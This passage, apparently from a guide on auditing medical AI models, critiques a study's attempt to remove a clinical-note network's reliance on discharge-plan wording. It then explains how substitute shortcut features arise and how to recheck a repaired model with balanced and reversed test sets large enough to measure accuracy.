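The network changed, but these numbers don't establish that it stopped relying on discharge plans. Masking any set of influential words might have made it more cautious, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not mask random words for comparison. After retraining, the SHAP values shifted from discharge terms to broader descriptions of the patient's condition and progress. This could have happened because the network had begun to judge recovery or because it had found other phrases that reveal the plan. In the paper's example, masking removes only "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain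 controlled", and the remaining words still show what the staff expect.

The choice of notes may have left another clue. For patients who stayed longer, the researchers excluded notes written from the day before discharge onwards. Taken literally, this rule would allow a note from the second day after surgery for a patient who stayed five days, and that note would reveal that the patient did not go home on the first day. Elsewhere the paper says the input was only notes from the day of surgery, so this may not have happened.

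Three further experiments would help to settle whether the reliance was removed or only moved:

- Delete the listed words from the test notes and run both versions again. If the retrained network no longer relies on those words, its predictions should barely change.
- Ask nurses to mark every sentence that expresses a discharge plan, in whatever words, and delete those sentences from the test notes. A large change in the predictions would mean that the reliance had moved to other wording.
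- Mask equally common words that have nothing to do with discharge and retrain. If the Brier score improves as much, the improvement is not evidence that the repair worked.

A set of decision trees that used only coded data, mainly procedure codes and demographic details, reached an AUROC of 0.95 and a Brier score of 0.042 on the same task. If those codes are available on the day of surgery, the hospital may not need the notes or a language network.

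### Substitute features

After a developer removes one shortcut, a network can easily switch to another, because the same source often creates several. If a developer crops out a hospital's mark but the hospital also compresses its images differently, the network can rely on the compression instead, and the developer will not detect the change by measuring accuracy at the original hospitals. Müller and Berens give the same warning, citing the COVID-19 networks that had several redundant shortcuts available.

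A repair that leaves the test score unchanged is ambiguous. The network may have had enough medical evidence all along, or it may have replaced one shortcut with another. A fall in the score is ambiguous too, since the repair may have removed useful information.

### The recheck

The auditor should first repeat the test that revealed the spurious feature, using the same patients and settings. If the test involved pasting a mark onto scans, the auditor should report how much the mark raised the predicted risk before and after the repair.

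Rechecking a network only with the measure that the repair was trained to improve is a mistake. For example, a gradient penalty will produce small gradients, but as the attribution examples showed, a network can rely on a mark even when the gradient at that mark is zero.

The auditor can then check whether the repaired network relies on substitutes for the removed feature, by testing the attributes on the original list that were correlated with it. If the removed feature was a hospital's mark, these would include image size, compression, machine and department. Grouping the repaired network's heatmaps again may reveal substitutes that were not on the list. If the developer can retrain the network several times, each copy is worth checking, because different copies may rely on different substitutes.

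The last check needs patients in whom the feature and the outcome are no longer linked. The benchmark's X-ray results show that a balanced set may not be enough. The unrepaired network had an AUROC of 0.79 on both the original and the balanced images, so the problem was visible only on the reversed set, where the AUROC was 0.46. A repaired network should score about the same on all three. If it scores clearly higher on the reversed set than on the balanced one, the repair may have overcorrected and taught the network to use the feature in the opposite direction.

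The patients used to test the repair must play no part in choosing it or its settings, and there must be enough of them to measure accuracy precisely. If the true accuracy in a rare group is 80%, an estimate from two patients has a standard error of 28 percentage points, compared with 4 for an estimate from 100. A hospital that cannot find 100 such patients in its archive should treat the repair as untested until it has collected them, which it may be able to do by, for example, running the model silently on new patients at a site where the spurious feature is not linked to the outcome.
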